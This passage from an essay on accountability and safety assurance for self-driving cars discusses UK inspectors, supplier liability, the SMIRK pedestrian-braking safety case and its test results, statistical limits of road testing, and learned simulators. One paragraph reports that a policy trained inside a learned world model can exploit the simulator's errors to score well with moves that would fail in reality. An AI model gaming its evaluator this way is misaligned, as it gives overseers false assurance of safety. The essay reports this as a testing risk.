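Insurers are therefore likely to pursue common errors and absorb the cost of rare ones. They may charge more to insure a car that crashes often, which gives its manufacturer a reason to improve it, but a higher premium does not show what the network got wrong.

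### The statutory inspectors

The 2024 Act requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors of automated vehicle incidents. Their main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They may investigate an incident that could have caused damage but didn't, such as a car passing a school bus while children are boarding.

Inspectors can demand information from anyone, order people not to disturb evidence, and search premises and seize equipment, normally with a warrant. They can also require the police to let them interview a witness before the police do. Anyone who obstructs or misleads them risks up to two years in prison. Inspectors must report their findings to the transport secretary. A report may include facts from which readers can infer blame, but it may not give an opinion on blame. Its recommendations, like the NTSB's,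 are not binding.

An inspector who discloses information or uses it for another purpose generally commits an offence, unless the law authorises this or the person who supplied the information consented. American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil suits for damages. The UK Parliament left it to later regulations to settle whether courts may use the inspectors' reports, so it is uncertain whether the Leeds insurer could use one against the manufacturer. The Department for Transport counted 12 delegated powers for the investigation function when the Act was still a bill.

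The Law Commissions wanted an independent investigation unit, and the Department for Transport describes the function as independent. But the inspectors are civil servants, and the transport secretary both sets their terms and authorises the vehicles. An inspector who traced a crash to a careless authorisation would have to criticise their own minister's decision. Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators also belong to the department, so the arrangement has precedent.

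### Can one company answer for its suppliers?

A self-driving car might combine maps from one firm with a network from another that was trained and tested on data from several more. Some respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence wanted the safety principles to cover the supply chain. The department replied that other parts of the regulatory system could deal better with many of the issues they raised. For example, the draft United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to have a safety management system and a structured safety case.

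The Act spares the self-driving entity from sanctions for an infraction only if a licensed operator's breach of its own duties was the whole cause. It contains no such exception when a supplier is at fault. If the Waymo on East Oltorf Street had belonged to a British scheme with a separate operator, the remote assistant's wrong "No" would probably not have protected the entity, because the badly designed question also contributed.

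This seems fair as an assignment of role responsibility. Porter and colleagues require such a role to be achievable, and a company can fulfil it without understanding every part of a supplier's network. It can insist on access to training records before signing the contract, test the car, reject an update, restrict where the car drives or take it off the road. The Act doesn't address the separate question of whether the company deserves moral blame for a fault hidden in a supplier's data.

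Getting evidence from suppliers may be harder. The regulator can send formal demands only to the entity and the operator, and can use them to summon people who have done paid work for those companies. A map supplier's engineers may fall outside that group. The inspectors could question them, and would then be best placed to trace an error to the supplier, but they cannot assign blame and might not be allowed to pass the answers to the regulator.

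### Progress by late 2026

The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans to put them before Parliament in 2027, according to Lightwood's ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), a summary of the minister's letter to Parliament's Transport Committee, gives late 2027 as the date for the full system. In June 2026 the department had yet to consult on the details of authorisation.

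Britain has no authorised self-driving entities yet, and no users-in-charge with immunity. The insurance rules have been in force since 21 April 2021, but they were written for vehicles on a government list. The 2024 Act will make them apply to authorised vehicles instead.

Companies can apply to run commercial pilots before then. To help assess the applications, government agencies have adapted driving examiners' methods into a set of behaviours to look for in a car. Unless the pilot car is on the 2018 Act's list, anyone it injures will have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, and may well have to explain what went wrong inside the car.

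## Building a safety case for a learned model

Companies seldom publish complete safety cases, with both the argument and the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), from a Swedish research project, presents one for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

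The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the argument into six stages, each with its own claim and evidence.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses and rebuilds that part, then measures the difference between the result and the original, which is usually larger for unfamiliar things. A few hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

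If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. If the anomaly detector rejects an object even once, SMIRK ignores it from then on and leaves the braking to the driver.

### Six claims and who would sign for them

The safety case for SMIRK does not assign any stage to a named person. The last column of the table lists, as a suggestion, someone with enough knowledge and authority to answer for each claim.

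| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Result | Who would sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets the safety requirements the system gives it, in the stated setting | Hazard analysis, description of the setting | Two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason | Carmaker's safety manager |
| Requirements | The component's targets address those hazards | Formal inspection by the project partners | Targets for accuracy, speed and robustness | Safety engineer |
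| Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data log, automated checks | 5,028 simulated scenes | Head of data |
| Training | The developers chose and trained the network suitably | Development log, internal tests | Too many false detections without the anomaly detector | Lead developer |
| Verification | The network meets its targets on images the developers never used | Tests by a separate company | Borg and colleagues report that it met them all | Lead tester, from outside the development team |
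| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the car | Simulated drives | The car always braked for pedestrians but hit two | Executive with the power to stop the release |

SMIRK works only on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian has to be upright, because SMIRK isn't designed to recognise someone sitting or lying on the road. A carmaker that kept this exclusion would have to defend it after an accident like Cruise's, in which the pedestrian was low on the ground.

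The partners also judged that a driver could usually brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but could do little about a car that braked for no reason. The first judgement depends on an attentive driver, which Rafaela Vasquez was not in Tempe.

The network had to detect at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. This figure came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues report that their tests supported it. A carmaker would also have to explain why missing up to 7 per cent is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such limits on the performance of existing systems, on standards or on the views of experts and users.

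The simulator offers eight human figures. The developers trained SMIRK on three, two men and a woman, and kept the others for testing. This was a good precaution, because a network can score well on familiar figures without recognising new ones. But nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody scripts it, so the network's examples of non-pedestrians were little more than empty scenery and a cylinder. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

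### What the verification results reveal

Engineers at Infotiv, a company that had not worked on the network, tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False or badly placed detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
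| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

In the last row, Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3 per cent, although their written requirement allows only 1 per cent. They give no reason for the difference. Neither version meets the written requirements, because the network alone makes too many false detections and the anomaly detector causes too many runs of misses.

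The anomaly detector also wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians within 50 metres, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian at that range from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues looked more closely at children, whom the network often missed at long range, and found the results within 80 metres acceptable. But 2,546 of the wrongly rejected images showed a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data.

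If the three figures in the test appeared equally often at close range, SMIRK missed the construction worker in more than 8 per cent of the worker's close-range images. That exceeds the 7 per cent limit, which Borg and colleagues checked for all pedestrians together and for children, but not for the worker. They also require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The detector had learned what is normal from three people, none dressed as a construction worker.

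For the final stage, the team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had slowed only to 15.99 when it hit her.

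They were about a second apart at the start, and a second of hard braking would normally slow a car by several metres per second. Borg and colleagues do not explain why this car hardly slowed. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was to brake, whether or not the car stopped in time.

The three authors who declared that the system had met its main requirements came from organisations that had helped develop the network. Developers and testers were therefore less separate at the last stage, where separation arguably matters most.

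Borg and colleagues also report that their industrial partners were "highly reluctant to put their names anywhere" if doing so might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the researchers removed most of the information about which partner contributed what. If companies are this cautious about a system that exists only in a simulator, a regulator that wants signatures on a real safety case will probably have to require them by law.

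### Checking predictions instead of labels

An image either contains a pedestrian or does not, and the simulator provides the correct answer. A world model's predictions are harder to check because they concern what would happen if the car braked, steered or carried on, and a recorded drive shows the result of only one of these actions.

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. Hawkins and colleagues mention a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers try evenly spaced values of these inputs and find the predictions safe at all but three points, so they gather more data around those points. This works with three inputs, but SMIRK's camera image has about 361,000 pixels, too many to test this way.

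The stages are also harder to separate when a system learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to such systems, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The reward used to train the vehicle also influences where it goes, and therefore what data it collects. The person who signs off on the data would have to know about choices made by the person who signs off on the training.

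Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A robot that retrains its self-model overnight would therefore need automatic tests, and somebody would have to answer for the pass mark. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "living" safety case, in which developers compare each version with the last and keep dated evidence that they can trace to earlier versions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds that developers should watch for evidence from the road that contradicts their assumptions. The violations after Waymo's school bus remedy would be an example of such evidence.

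### The arithmetic of failure-free miles

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by driving a very long way without an accident. Suppose a car has a constant rate of λ fatal crashes per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

e^(−λn).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

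This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. Suppose the target is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads, and treat each death as a separate event. The car then needs

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, likewise cite an estimate of hundreds of millions of kilometres.

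Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same over that time, but Waymo changed its software at least twice between August and November 2025.

The same method shows that a few tests establish little. Even if SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios had been a random sample of real situations, passing all 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent.

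Less serious events provide evidence faster. If an event happens once per million miles in ordinary traffic, a car needs only about three million miles without one to show that it does at least as well. But the developer has to argue that avoiding such events also prevents deaths. A fleet's overall record can also hide a specific danger, as it did with the cars that passed stopped school buses.

### What survives retraining

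After retraining, the description of the setting, the hazards and the requirements may still hold, but the test results apply only to the old network. SMIRK's developers can easily rerun their simulated tests, but the verification images slowly lose their value if the developers use each result to choose the next version. Hawkins and colleagues want such images kept from developers, who might otherwise correct particular failures without improving the network overall. A company that retrains often will therefore need new verification images from time to time.

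Road miles are much more expensive to replace. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence an assessor can safely reuse, given some confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one, rather than treating that evidence as either fully valid or worthless. The method covers every set of prior beliefs that fits the assessor's assumptions and reports the least favourable result.

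In one example, a car moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving, compared with 14 per cent of winter driving. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 89.9 per cent, but about 120 more failure-free summer situations would do the same. Further winter driving adds progressively less confidence.

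Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. The main difficulty would be justifying the 90 per cent. Weather records can support the belief that summer is easier, but a better average score does not show that a retrained network is no worse in rare situations. An assessor who could not justify much confidence in the new version would have to give much less weight to the miles driven by the old one.

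### Testing a driver inside a learned simulator

Simulation can add many more miles of testing if the simulator is accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, failures that occur only in simulation, from false confidence, when failures that would occur on the road don't appear in simulation. They reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported measurements in more than one of four categories: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

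SMIRK largely avoids this problem because its developers built it for the same simulator they tested it in. For a real car, Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that the simulator represents actual conditions. They warn that differences in friction are very difficult to simulate, so the warehouse robot would need tests on a real wet floor.

A learned simulator may also share errors with the driving software it tests. Engineers write the physics of a conventional simulator and can check its parts separately. The Waymo World Model instead generates tornadoes and floods from what it has learned. If a company trained both its driving software and its simulator on recordings without flooded roads, the software might drive into deep water and the simulator might show the car coming out unharmed. Wang and colleagues warn that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of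 the system it evaluates.

Suppose the driving software makes a mistake in 1 per cent of situations. If the simulator's errors are independent of the software's and hide 5 per cent of those mistakes, testers will overlook mistakes in 5 situations out of 10,000. If the simulator shares most of the software's blind spots and hides 80 per cent of the mistakes, testers will overlook them in 80 situations out of 10,000.

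According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a policy trained inside the simulator can learn to exploit the model's errors, such as objects that vanish or pass through each other. It then scores well with movements that would fail in the real world.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for learned simulators that generate video.

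| Level | What developers must demonstrate | What a test result is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic | Nothing as safety evidence |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different scenes | Still nothing |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and for a declared time, and the simulator refuses other conditions | Valid within those limits |
| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the driver's | Outside the limits, failures are visible but results still don't count |
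| L4 | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | Safety evidence, within the limits |

The lower levels were tried on two openly available driving models, Vista and Epona. Vista's video looked more realistic on both measures of visual quality, but Epona followed instructions better. The simulated car carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54 per cent of Epona's clips and 33 per cent of Vista's, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. A company that chose its simulator by appearance would therefore have picked the worse one for testing.

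Both models reached L1. For L2, Oefinger and colleagues measured only how long the simulated car followed its commanded path. The average error stayed within 1.8 metres, or half a lane, for 3.2 seconds in Epona and 1.6 seconds in Vista. SMIRK can start to respond almost four seconds before a collision, so neither model could be trusted to simulate a whole emergency. Both were also poor at simulating starts and stops, which matters a great deal when testing brakes or how a car behaves at a school bus.

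The recordings may partly explain this. Human drivers seldom brake violently or swerve without a reason, so a model trained on their driving has few examples of what happens when a car does. A new driving system may choose those actions.

The Waymo World Model may be much better than these two, but it would need the same kinds of evidence. L4 is especially difficult to reach for tornadoes, because there are hardly any real drives to compare with the simulated ones. Engineers can still investigate a failure in a simulated tornado, but a success is weak evidence that the car would cope with a real one. The Gemini Robotics Team's comparison with real trials was closer to L4, but even there the simulator gave the wrong success rates, though it ranked the policies correctly.

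Investigators would also need to know how a company produced each simulated test. *WM-Cov* (2026) warns that conclusions from generated tests are weak if nobody can report the prompt, random seed, route and planner used to produce them. The person who signs off on the simulator should be independent of the team that built the driving software.

### Safety cases for the whole system

AMLAS deals only with the learned component. York's SACE method covers the whole autonomous system, including parts that engineers wrote by hand. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), SACE has eight stages and derives the safety requirements from an analysis of the system in its environment. In that analysis, a carmaker assessing SMIRK would have to consider the driver's attention and the brakes that hardly slowed the car.

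UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and Koopman was its main author. It requires a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment of it, but it does not set a pass mark for driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that it encourages developers to use evidence from operation. ISO/PAS 8800, which concerns AI in road vehicles, is narrower. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described the draft as guidance for safety-related functions that use machine learning. The published version covers the AI's data, training, testing and monitoring in use.

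A carmaker could therefore use AMLAS for the pedestrian network, ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI in the vehicle, and SACE or UL 4600 for the complete system. None of these specifies how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, so the company would have to propose a figure and defend it.

Aurora, the driverless truck company, has published the outline of its safety case. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five further claims support it: that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Under "continuously improving", Aurora commits to learning from its trucks' experience on the road. But the outline omits most of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check Aurora's safety case as they can check SMIRK's.

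### The safety case after an accident

Suppose a carmaker adapted SMIRK for real roads, kept its network and safety case, and one of the cars failed to brake for a road worker. If the worker sued for negligence, the company could use the safety case to show that it had taken care by analysing the hazards, using new figures for verification and having another company do the testing. Because the safety case predated the accident, it would also help a court judge what the company knew at the time without hindsight.

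The worker's lawyer would probably point to the 2,546 rejected images of a construction worker. These were a warning in the company's own files, and specific enough to act on. Engineers could have added workers to the training data or changed the anomaly detector, and whoever signed for verification would have to explain why nobody did. That is a fairer question than why the network rejected one particular image, which perhaps nobody could answer.

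Under strict liability, the company's care would not be a defence, but the test results could help the worker prove a defect. In the European Union, they could also defeat the development-risk defence. In Britain, a thorough safety case could help a company accused of giving the regulator false safety information.

A safety case is therefore risky for the company that writes it, and lawyers may advise engineers to record fewer doubts. The behaviour of SMIRK's industrial partners suggests this worry is realistic. Courts can penalise a company for withholding a document, but it is harder for them to demand one that was never written. A legal duty to prepare a safety case would reduce the advantage of leaving doubts unrecorded.

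Critics also argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them start from the claim that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among several criticisms, along with the difficulty of expressing uncertainty.

One example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. His 2009 report criticised individuals by name.

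SMIRK's safety case has traces of the same problem. It tested one requirement against a looser limit than the written one and reported that everything had passed. It examined the results for children, which were the worst for the network alone, but not those for the construction worker, which became much worse with the anomaly detector added.

The best reply is that without a safety case, engineers would hold the same beliefs and outsiders would be less likely to find the mistakes. SMIRK's requirements and results are public, so anyone can discover both problems with it. AMLAS also requires independent verification and a log of the network's expected errors, so developers must record some evidence against their own safety case.

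These safeguards work only if somebody reads the safety case to find faults. A reviewer whom the company selects and pays has some of the incentives Exponent had when it worked for Cruise. A regulator or an insurer could appoint the reviewer instead, and give them access to the test data and enough time to rerun the tests.
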